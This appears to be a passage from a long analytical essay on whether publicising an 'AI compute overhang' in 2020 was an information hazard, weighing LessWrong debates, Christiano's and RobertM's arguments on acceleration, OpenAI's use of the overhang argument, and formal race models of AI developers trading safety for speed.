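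Those figures imply an expected return of $700 billion on an investment of $1 billion. Even with a 1 in 500 chance of success, the expected return would be $2 billion, so the investment would still look good. If executives reasoned this way, they would have invested long before GPT-3. Some may have thought the odds were even worse than 1 in 500. They may also have doubted that the first company to build the technology would keep much of the trillion dollars, a problem Jones called commoditisation.

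Large companies also divide the authority to spend. One reader wondered how many people at Google could sign a cheque for even $15 million, and noted that at least one of them would have to believe in a large market for GPT-3. The reader wasn't convinced there was one. A 100-fold model at Jones's higher price would cost more than 20 times that and need approval from more senior people. Even if publicity convinced an engineer or a middle manager, that person would still have to convince someone above them.

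### The moderator's decision

LessWrong's moderators "curate" selected posts, recommending them and sending them to more readers. One moderator curated Jones's post, praising its many small estimates and Branwen's account of the laboratories, but admitted some concern about "infohazard-like risks" in promoting the idea of an overhang. The site's staff were already familiar with the problem. In March 2020, Ben Pace's *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies* had discussed whether to delete posts that might do harm, and had treated AI capabilities and bioweapons as separate areas. After talking to several people, the moderator decided that curating Jones's post would add little risk. When a commenter asked what had settled the matter, the moderator gave a mixture of reasons.

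One argument for discussing an overhang openly was that it helps people coordinate. The moderator believed that many people in machine learning already held Jones's view, so slightly reducing their number would achieve little, while a good summary of the arguments could create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Two laboratories may each be willing to slow down if the other does, but they need this kind of knowledge before either can safely propose it. The same knowledge can also make a competitor hurry, because an executive who learns that every rival has read the argument has more reason to move first.

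The LessWrong user Vaniver described a related difficulty in a discussion of whether OpenAI's work was making the world safer. People talk in public both to work out what is true and to coordinate what they do, and the two are hard to separate. Someone who thinks OpenAI is dangerous may choose the words most likely to change its behaviour, even if blunter ones would settle the question faster. The people who know most about a laboratory are usually close to it, so they have the most reason to be careful. Naming three researchers who are increasing the risk is much harder than naming three who are reducing it. Public discussion of an overhang has the same problem, because the people who knew best whether Google was about to spend $1 billion were probably the least free to say so.

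The moderator also argued that Jones's post emphasised safety more than most of its kind, and that any replacement probably would not. The text offers little support for this. Jones wrote that he was worried, and near the end he hoped for a model that would not challenge human supremacy, but he did not describe how a larger model might cause harm or how to prevent it. Most of the post is about prices and budgets. The technology site Slashdot carried an extract from *Are we in an AI overhang?* on 28 July 2020. The extract opened with a note of alarm but otherwise read like a pitch to investors, ending with Jones's remark that executives only had to start thinking about profits.

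The last reason was that the post had already spread. It had done well on Hacker News, and the moderator expected curation to reach mainly people who cared about safety, so holding it back from LessWrong would mainly hurt them. That is a good reason to curate a post that is already popular. But anyone who forwards something already in circulation can give the same reason, and it could not have justified publishing the post in the first place.

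The argument circulated widely, but many technically minded readers were not persuaded. Slashdot's readers left 85 comments that summer, many of them scornful. One called GPT-3 a glorified auto-correct, and others expected another cycle of hype and collapse, although a few thought GPT-3 might do useful office work, such as sending customers' complaints to the right department. Slashdot's readers are not, however, representative of people with billion-dollar budgets.

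### Kosoy's call for a policy

The moderator had decided a single case by asking around. In September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), asked for a more systematic approach in a LessWrong post, *Needed: AI infohazard policy*. ArnoldIT's blog summary *Infohazards* (2020) quotes the post's premise that if AI is dangerous, research into AI might be dangerous too.

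A commenter objected that the wider AI research community would have to be involved in any guidelines, because rules imposed from outside make people defensive. Kosoy answered that the guidelines were for her own work and that of other alignment researchers. She thought most of what the wider AI community did was actively harmful. That community worried her more than the general public did, and she wanted to withhold information from it.

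By that standard, Jones's post reached the wrong people, since Hacker News is full of programmers and AI researchers. But a policy for alignment researchers could have done little about it, because Jones had used published prices and company budgets, and people outside the field could have done the same sums. Kosoy's approach makes more sense for a new technique that only a few people understand. Even there, progress toward practical rules was slow. When Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal policy in July 2022, it noted that very few posts had turned the discussion into rules people could follow. Kosoy was among those who gave feedback on the policy.

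### Potency and rarity

In *Information hazards*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Aird (2020) had already proposed a simple two-part test for people to apply before worrying about what they publish. The first part is the information's potency, which depends on how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. The second is its counterfactual rarity, meaning how few people already know it or would soon find it out anyway. Rarity is higher if the discovery takes specialised knowledge, if it is counterintuitive, or if few people have an incentive to look for it or pass it on.

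Information that isn't potent needs no further thought. If it is both potent and rare, such as a new way to engineer a virus, whoever has it should consider withholding it. Aird's example of potent information that is no longer rare is that nuclear weapons are possible. Hiding this would now be pointless, so the remaining work is to control nuclear materials and build norms against making the weapons.

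If the overhang was real, Jones's claim was certainly potent. A 100-fold jump in the scale of AI within months could affect nearly everyone.

The overhang argument does much worse on rarity. The calculation needed only a few published numbers and some multiplication. Jones had picked up the subject from a remark about hardware overhang in another LessWrong post, and Branwen was making much the same argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters would need only thousands of graphics chips and budgets of $10 million to $100 million, and he looked forward to systems 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. The companies that could use the information had a strong commercial incentive to find it for themselves. The only evidence for rarity is that many researchers found the conclusion hard to believe.

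People who discover something alarming tend to overestimate how rare their insight is. A reader of Aird's post quoted the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who had discussed this tendency on a podcast in 2017. Around 2010, some of Critch's friends were sure that nobody in government would see the importance of superintelligence within a decade, and then Barack Obama talked about it in an interview. Critch still advised anyone who found good evidence that human-level AI was close to consult three trusted people before writing a blog post about it. He argued that small risks add up. If 100 people each take an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. The moderator followed something like this procedure before curating the post, but Jones had already published it by then.

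Aird's test counts how many people know something but ignores how many believe it or think about it. *Information Hazards*, LessWrong's reference page, reproduces Bostrom's typology, which has a separate category, "attention hazard", for the harm done by drawing attention to something potent, even if people could already have known it. Jones's post fits this category well, because all his numbers were public, but he put them in one place, added them up and told executives what they might be missing.

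By the spring of 2021 Jones had evidence for Branwen's view that the information was widely known but few people were convinced by it. He called his post "pretty 'shrill'" and explained that he had mistaken his own highly unusual reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even in circles where he would have expected it. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger projects, but convincing the people who held the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". He added that he was not unhappy about this.

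This also reduces the expected benefit of a warning. If even people already worried about AI did not change their plans, the post can't have prepared the world much either.

It is harder to decide whether a laboratory should disclose its unpublished results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that developers who share the results of dangerous-capability tests could tip off competitors about coming products. Because such results often track a model's general ability, a competitor might learn that it was falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. These results can strongly influence competitors, and few people have them because outsiders cannot work them out from public prices. Jones did not face this sort of decision, but OpenAI did before it released GPT-3.

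### Who could be persuaded

Silence helps only if some funder would start a large project after hearing the argument and would not start one otherwise. Jones expected the companies to act on GPT-3 within months, so their chance of starting such a project would be close to 1 whether or not the argument spread. Branwen expected most of them not to listen, so their chance would be close to 0 in either case. On both views, publicity would make little difference, and Jones's post was fairly harmless.

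That conclusion is less secure on Branwen's view, because one exception is enough to undermine it. Suppose ten possible funders decide independently. Whether or not the argument spreads, a sceptic has a 1 per cent chance of starting a project and a committed funder has a 95 per cent chance. A persuadable funder's chance rises from 20 to 50 per cent if it spreads. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

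| Ten possible funders | Chance that at least one starts, argument kept quiet | Chance that at least one starts, argument publicised |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sceptics | 10% | 10% |
| Nine sceptics, one persuadable | 27% | 54% |
| Eight sceptics, one persuadable, one committed | 96% | 98% |

If every other funder is sceptical, a single persuadable one doubles the chance of a large project. Once another funder has committed, persuading this one hardly changes the chance that a project will begin, although it could add a competitor. Silence would therefore have been most valuable if Branwen was right about every company but one.

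Branwen's essay suggests looking for the exception among Chinese AI companies, which he called a question mark. He saw some interest there in general intelligence and less hostility to it than in the West, but he also thought that easy money for surveillance and online shopping was drawing the companies away from it. People could change their minds, as Branwen had, but he changed his after reading OpenAI's results, which every company could also read.

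To make the difference, Jones's thousand-word LessWrong post would have had to persuade a funder whom GPT-3 and the API had not. It is easier to imagine the post helping an employee who already believed in scaling and wanted a short argument to show someone with a budget. Even then, silence would have delayed the project only until the employee wrote the argument independently. If Jones was right about the companies, that delay could not have been long.

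## The argument that earlier investment makes later jumps smaller

Suppose silence had worked, and no executive had taken Jones's calculation seriously until 2024. In 2020, $1 billion at the V100 price would have bought a training run about 275 times the size of GPT-3's. If the price of compute halved every two years, the same sum would have bought a run about 1,100 times the size by 2024. Whoever spent the money then would have made a larger jump, with no models of intermediate size to learn from. People who reason this way think that developers should use up an overhang early and that successful silence could do harm.

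A LessWrong user made this argument in August 2020, in the same discussion of OpenAI that Vaniver joined. The user compared models that anyone could scale up for much less than tens of billions of dollars to "unexploded uranium sitting around", which researchers were refining a few micrograms at a time. The user thought the worst outcome would be to solve all the hard problems of AI without trying the easy, large versions, because the last step to superhuman AI would then take only money. Scaling up early might speed up progress slightly, the user argued, but people would see what was coming, and further improvements would take research and thought.

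The comparison assumes that someone will eventually scale up and that other research continues at the same pace until then. If large models attract researchers and money, scaling up early adds to the uranium. Another LessWrong commenter later used the same image to argue the opposite, that progress on capabilities leaves more "digital fissile material" lying around, especially when people publish and promote it.

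### One day now for half a day later

Much of Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) concerns language-model agents, programs such as AutoGPT that call a language model repeatedly to plan a task and carry it out in steps. He wrote the essay at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tests whether AI models could be dangerous, to explain why he wanted the team to publish more of its findings. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, cheap improvements would be left unmade and accumulate as what he called "dry tinder". Once the incentives grew, investment would rise quickly and developers would make those improvements in a rush.

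He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because the easy improvements would already have been made, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a day when AI systems are very powerful is probably worth two days now, and in many cases much more, because researchers can then study failures in systems close to the ones they worry about, and governments respond largely to what AI can already do.

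Let r be the number of days returned for each day of acceleration, and v the value of a later day measured in present days. Then:

net value = r × v − 1

With v = 2, the result is −1 if r = 0, because the day is lost. It is 0 if r = 0.5, and 0.8 if r = 0.9. The table adds other values of v and a row for the case where early speed leads to even more speed later.

| Days returned (r) | Net value, v = 1 | Net value, v = 2 | Net value, v = 4 |
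|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Acceleration is beneficial only if r is greater than 1/v, and Christiano's central guesses make the two equal. If every value of r from 0 to 0.9 were equally likely, the average would be 0.45, and at v = 2 each day of acceleration would produce a net loss of a tenth of a day. A higher v would give a better result, and Christiano expected v to be higher for policy work. He thought an extra day for policy in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years before, and he expected several more doublings.

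Christiano said he was ambivalent about the net effect of better agents, but tentatively guessed it was positive. He strongly discouraged anyone from deliberately accelerating them to improve safety, because ordinary AI researchers would already be looking for the same improvements. He also thought agents were an unusually favourable case for reasons unrelated to overhang. A person can follow each step an agent takes, and an agent can reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model. One critic expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks instead, which would make the steps much harder to follow.

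### Where the returned time comes from

The value of r depends on what limits progress later, as a small model with invented numbers shows. Suppose that better software and more hardware each double AI capability once a year, and that dangerous AI is ten doublings, or five years, away. Suppose also that only five software doublings are within reach. If somebody finds two of those five at once, AI gains a year's progress immediately. Software then runs out after three years instead of five, with eight doublings complete. Hardware alone has to supply the last two, which takes two years instead of one. Dangerous AI still arrives in year five, so the lost year has come back in full (r = 1), and at the end, when Christiano thinks time is most valuable.

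But suppose the early success also excites investors, so that hardware grows by one and a half doublings a year. Dangerous AI then arrives after three years and four months, and the last two doublings take 11 months. The one-year advance shortens the wait by 20 months, so r is about −0.7.

Christiano allowed r to be negative. If every kind of AI progress came a day earlier, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day sooner, so he reasoned that r must average zero across all of them. He thought r was probably above zero for software and for spending specific to machine learning, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of chips.

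Buying existing chips uses up spare money and makes the next increase harder. Christiano's example was that if AI laboratories bought every available graphics chip in 2023, they would get an immediate boost, but the next boost would have to wait for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. Jones's 100-fold project would have made the next increase harder in this way, but by buying a whole quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales, it would also have given Nvidia a strong reason to expand.

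Christiano also imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and more, but worse, computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk. Developers would have found it too hard to increase spending much further, so progress would have been slower and easier to regulate. AI would already have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving less room for extra copies, and any runaway self-improvement would probably have been several times slower. Society became better prepared between 2012 and 2022, but he did not think this made up for the difference.

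Christiano's example leaves out some of the difficulty. He gave no calculation showing that $250 million would have bought enough computers in 2012. He also took the larger research community for granted, but the extra researchers would presumably have kept working on AI after finishing GPT-4 and might have attracted others.

By 2023 Christiano thought further acceleration was harmful in expectation, because society was investing much more in understanding AI and was already on course for very rapid growth in computing. In a separate discussion he said faster progress had probably been good on balance until around GPT-3. On that view, a modest acceleration when Jones published his post would have done little good or harm. Christiano added that he might later change his mind about 2023 too, if it turned out that really good safety work began only when researchers had dangerous systems to study.

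### The case for sharing what models can do

Christiano was much more confident that publishing information on capabilities was worthwhile. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from acceleration, even leaving aside the special case of agents. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of per cent. Developers who underestimate their own models may protect them too weakly against theft, or wrongly believe that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments need to know about dangerous capabilities before they can respond, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend.

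He gave several reasons for expecting the harm to be small. Some of the time lost to early investment is regained later. The people most excited about scaling were already running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. They also knew the models well from using them, so published results would mainly inform outsiders. He also doubted that particular inventions depended much on publicity. People independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3.

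This ratio doesn't apply directly to Jones's post. In July 2020 few funders were competing for scarce chips, so persuading one more could have made a large difference. The benefits were probably also smaller, because Jones wrote mainly about costs. Christiano had helped set up ARC Evals and acknowledged that his case might look suspiciously one-sided. He said he had supported the project because he already believed its work would do much more good than harm.

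Christiano also considered a case closer to Jones's situation, in which existing language models could already transform the world if someone designed the right agent. In that case, he thought, by far the most important task would be to notice the overhang and slow down progress past GPT-4. This is a reason to tell people about an overhang, but only if they respond by holding back.

### Momentum and the supply of chips

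Some of Christiano's critics at Conjecture argued that a small advance early on an exponential curve could bring catastrophe much closer, because progress compounds. An alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind replied that such an advance brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that doubles it overnight brings each milestone forward by one year. The "small increase" in the critics' graph looked large only because it equaled between a third and a half of all the time remaining.

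The reply is correct, even for curves steeper than an exponential. Whenever the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, getting a day ahead brings later progress forward by exactly one day. But r is then zero, so the reply undermines both Christiano's claim that half a day is returned later and the critics' claim that the gain compounds. Either effect requires progress to depend on something besides capability, such as the supply of chips or investors' enthusiasm. Early progress gives back some time later if that other input keeps to its own schedule, and shortens timelines further if the input speeds up in response.

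Christiano thought the previous ten years favoured his view, and wrote that he had not really seen anyone set out the alternative. OpenAI has since described something close to that alternative as its business strategy. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), where she announced test results for OpenAI's first custom chip, finance chief Sarah Friar wrote that more capable models lead to better products, which increase demand and use, which in turn help OpenAI improve the whole system again. OpenAI needs investors, so it has a strong reason to describe its progress as compounding, but designing its own chips is also the kind of response that would make r negative.

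*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which the LessWrong writer RobertM drafted in August 2023 and published in May 2024, applies a similar objection to a pause in large training runs. RobertM argued that anyone who thinks an overhang would make a pause harmful is claiming that a side effect outweighs the main effect, and should have to show it. During a pause, chipmakers would expect less demand and invest less in new designs and factories. Fewer people would enter the field, and engineers would build fewer of the tools that large training runs need. Developers would need time to make up for this afterwards.

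RobertM also pointed out that people who want more time with powerful models often expect that period to last only a couple of years anyway. To shorten it much, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. RobertM thought the shortage of AI chips in 2023 was strong evidence that they could not do so that quickly.

One reader disagreed and estimated how far developers could jump after a three-year pause. Hardware would improve 64-fold, algorithms would contribute at least another 64-fold, and companies would be willing to spend eight times as much, multiplying to about 32,000. For hardware, the reader assumed three generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times better than the last. But the two cards the reader compared came out about two years apart, so three years would bring about one and a half generations, or an eightfold improvement. Using eight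 for both hardware and algorithms reduces the total to about 500. That is still a large jump, although much of the growth would also have happened without a pause, only more gradually.

The two sides were partly imagining different pauses. Several readers pointed out that a limit on the largest training runs would leave most other demand for chips intact, because people would still run existing models and play video games. RobertM's objection is stronger against a pause that also reduces research and investment.

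In 2020 the reader's assumption about hardware would have been fairly safe, because GPT-3 had accounted for so little of Nvidia's sales. Keeping language models small would hardly have slowed chip development, so an overhang would have kept growing. The argument weakens as chipmaking comes to depend on AI, because slowing AI then slows hardware too. A later LessWrong discussion extended this point to electricity, citing companies' efforts to build and restart nuclear power stations for data centres.

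Some of the disagreement arises because people define "overhang" differently. In *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), the AI governance researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reported that friends gave him different definitions, and advised people to define the term or avoid it. The most popular definition was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which he thought was useless because sufficiently good methods could produce such an AI with very little hardware. He preferred to define overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One reader distinguished this from how much the first human-level AI could improve its own algorithms. Spending more in 2020 would have reduced the overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense, but not necessarily the room for algorithmic improvement.

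In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Stein-Perlman argued that a restriction on training compute would cause rapid progress afterwards only if it ended or failed suddenly and developers could catch up to roughly where they would otherwise have been. Silence has no fixed end date, so companies might lose their doubts at different times, though a single impressive product could still convince them all at once. AI Impacts also looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*). This is some evidence against expecting a sudden rebound, although few technologies improve as directly as AI does from buying more of the same hardware.

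### OpenAI's use of the argument

OpenAI used the idea of an overhang to defend building advanced AI sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive early and be followed by a slow takeoff, meaning that AI would then improve slowly. An early arrival seemed likely to make takeoff slower "due to less of a compute overhang", since there would be less spare computing power for AGI to expand into. OpenAI also planned to release increasingly powerful systems over time, so that people and institutions could adjust gradually.

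Two outsiders tried to reconstruct the reasoning in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), though neither fully accepted it. They acknowledged that it would be safer still if AGI arrived later and the takeoff were equally slow. The case for hurrying therefore depends on whether waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. They suggested that it could if computing power suddenly became more plentiful, more laboratories joined the race, or a moratorium on large training runs left capacity unused.

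One of their readers estimated that the world was trading six months now for three months later, which matches Christiano's r of 0.5. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it (v = 10), which makes the net value of one day's acceleration 4, compared with zero at Christiano's v of 2. The case for hurrying thus depends heavily on v, which nobody has measured. A third reader objected that companies can bring AGI forward much more easily than they can choose the speed of takeoff, which depends mostly on the technology.

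Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI's statement to ExxonMobil promising to follow environmentalists' advice once climate change becomes a real threat. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he noted that a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would wait for people to adjust to each system before releasing the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

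Alexander also doubted that anyone would recover the lost time or put it to good use. DeepMind and OpenAI each hoped to build a lead, but competitors soon caught up. Alignment researchers told him that existing models already gave them plenty to study. One said that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Companies that had hurried would also have to become cautious just as their products became most valuable. In the formula, if people wasted half of the returned time, v would fall from 2 to 1, and acceleration would be a net loss for any r below 1.

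He considered the possibility that OpenAI was an ordinary company making attractive statements for commercial reasons. He said he was trying to resist that conclusion, and he welcomed the commitments in the statement. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Governance of superintelligence* was less patient. When OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", the commenter joked that the margin must have been too small to contain the reasoning.

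The charge of self-interest became harder to dismiss in February 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that this contradicted Altman's statement from a year earlier, because more chips would increase the overhang he had claimed to worry about. Another critic, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the article, wrote that OpenAI would not be believed if it used the overhang argument while vastly expanding hardware.

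Altman might have answered that chips in constant use are not an overhang. But the half-day Christiano expects to get back depends on later progress being slow, partly because new chips and factories take years to build, and Altman planned to build them faster.

An argument can be true even if a company profits from it. But OpenAI drew a much stronger conclusion from this one than Christiano did. It was defending speeding up AI development as a whole, while he would not recommend accelerating even language-model agents.

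## What race models say about revealing capabilities

OpenAI and its critics were arguing about when advanced AI should arrive. The danger also depends on how careful its developers are, and a developer who knows how it compares with its rivals may take less care. Researchers have studied this with formal models of a race in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Two of the models lead to different conclusions about whether the race is more dangerous when competitors know each other's capabilities.

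### A race the best team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

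Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score, skill matters more than risk-taking when µ is high.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. Suppose no team knows even its own capability. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at:

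s = µ / (e × n)

If each team knows only its own capability, x, a strong team has less reason to cut corners because it will probably win without doing so. Its safety is:

s = x / (e × n − e + 1)

If everyone knows everything, what matters is the gap, Δ, between the two best teams. The second team can win by reducing its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where the two are equal:

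s = Δ / e

In all three cases s stops at 1. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 70% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's capability makes the close race in the first row much more dangerous and the lopsided race in the second row perfectly safe. The average risk rises because close races are common. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from races like the third, where even the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. As µ grows, such races become unlikely much faster than close races do.

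The zeros depend on setting µ to 2, the lowest value at which two ignorant teams with full enmity take every precaution. At µ = 1, the average risk is 50 per cent if neither team knows anything, and 67 per cent whether each knows only its own capability or both know both. Lower enmity can make it safer for both to know both. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is then 42 per cent, compared with 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability. Ignorance on all sides is never worse than either alternative, which Armstrong and colleagues presented as an example of Bostrom's information hazard.

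### Adding luck

The second model comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They wrote about states racing for a military technology, but kept most of the earlier set-up. Their main change was to let the weaker side win by luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability:

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

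The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. If a state is ahead by 0.3 after subtracting safety, it wins 57 per cent of the time at m = 1, 82 per cent at m = 5 and 95 per cent at m = 10. As m approaches infinity, the model approaches the earlier one.

The case of two states that know they are evenly matched shows why luck matters. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by m × ε/4, and winning is again worth s × e. The added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, so each state chooses s = 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, they take every precaution as long as m is 2 or less. At m = 4 the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, and at m = 10 it is 80 per cent. In the race without luck, they would take no precautions.

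A known close race, the worst case for Armstrong and colleagues, quickly becomes safer as luck plays a larger part. Under secrecy, a state that knows it is weak takes risks because it expects to lose otherwise, and luck lets more of these reckless states win. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore found public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at m = 6. The average gap in capability between two states is then 0.48, and a state ahead by that much after subtracting safety would win about 95 per cent of the time. Openness does not keep getting worse beyond that point. With the same µ and e, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49.5 per cent under both public and private knowledge.

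They also let overall safety depend on the loser's precautions, since a losing state may still run dangerous tests. This makes every version of the race riskier, because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. Suppose neither state knows anything about capabilities, enmity is total, and both states' precautions count equally toward overall safety. Each state then takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's counted, unless full precautions were already its best choice by a wide margin.

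Their historical evidence is mixed. They use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can lead a state that thinks it is behind to take risks. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, the US had built 40. But it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, although a state that knows it is far ahead should have been able to relax.

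The lopsided race is safe only if a competitor that knows it is far behind gives up. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found signs of the opposite in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and unsafe moves added to the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often, as did players whose opponent had just chosen it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models. The gaps were also small enough to close within a few rounds, so the results apply more to competitors who are slightly behind than to those with no hope of catching up.

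### Which race 2020 resembled

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case where no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. The scaling laws changed this by letting a company that accepted Jones's calculation turn its budget into a rough forecast of the model it could build. The company could do the same for its rivals, because Jones used published budgets, but it could not see what they had already built in private.

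Companies could therefore learn about their own capabilities from the overhang argument, as well as about their rivals'. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 0 to 33 per cent when teams learn their own capability, and by another 8 points when they also learn their rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising their results on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive, but they were comparing private knowledge with public knowledge. They also proved that private knowledge is never safer than complete ignorance, so telling companies what they can build may be hazardous even in a race where luck matters a lot.

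Emery-Xu and colleagues expected a race's decisiveness, m, to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when developers have to search among many ideas for one that works. GPT-3 scaled up 100-fold fits the first description. If money reliably buys capability, whoever spends more should win, and by Jones's figures Google, Amazon and Microsoft had roughly equal budgets. Both models predict the most corner-cutting in this kind of race, which is close, public and decisive.

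But doubts about the scaling law, networking and what models with a lower loss could do all made it less certain that the biggest spender would win, which suggests a lower m. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about language models could add to the danger if rapid progress was less certain than people believed.

Both models treat decisiveness as a fixed fact that every competitor knows, but competitors act on what they believe about it. Jones's post in effect argued that m was high. If it convinced two evenly matched companies with full enmity that m was 4 rather than 2, each would halve its precautions, even if m were really 2. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans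 to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and they were spending heavily and working in secret.

A more basic problem is that both race models describe a single race with a final winner. Jones's worry depended only on someone building a far more useful language model, and a company that did so in 2021 would have had to keep competing afterwards. It is also unclear which precautions a company would have skipped to finish a larger GPT-3 sooner. The race models fit an overhang better if the next jump in scale would produce AI powerful enough to decide the race.

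### Monitoring, newcomers and governments

In both models each competitor chooses once and cannot respond to its rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the model by Armstrong and colleagues therefore leaves out questions of observing rivals and coordinating over time. These questions do arise in a later model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, presented in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In it, two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research.

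Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can see each other's models only after a delay. If safety advances at half the top speed of development and the delay is one year, a firm can race in secret and be half a year ahead before its rival notices. If the risk is low, the firms race whatever the delay. At intermediate levels of risk, both will hold back only if the delay is short enough, and if the risk is high enough, they can hold back however long the delay. This supports the LessWrong moderator's point that shared knowledge helps people coordinate, but the knowledge that helps here is about models that firms are building in private. Jones's readers learned about budgets, which would not reveal whether a firm was keeping to an agreement.

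All three models also fix the number of competitors, whereas the main worry in 2020 was that publicity would create new ones. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to show how much a new competitor might matter. It keeps µ at 2 and adds a third team, then repeats the calculation with half the enmity.

| Teams and what they know | Risk of disaster, e = 1 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 |
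|---|---|---|
| Two teams, each knows its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Two teams, all capabilities known | 42% | 23% |
| Three teams, each knows its own capability | 50% | 25% |
| Three teams, all capabilities known | 53% | 32% |

With full enmity and private capabilities, adding a third team raises the risk by 17 points, about twice as much as revealing the capabilities of the first two teams does. But if skill matters enough and enmity is moderate, adding teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

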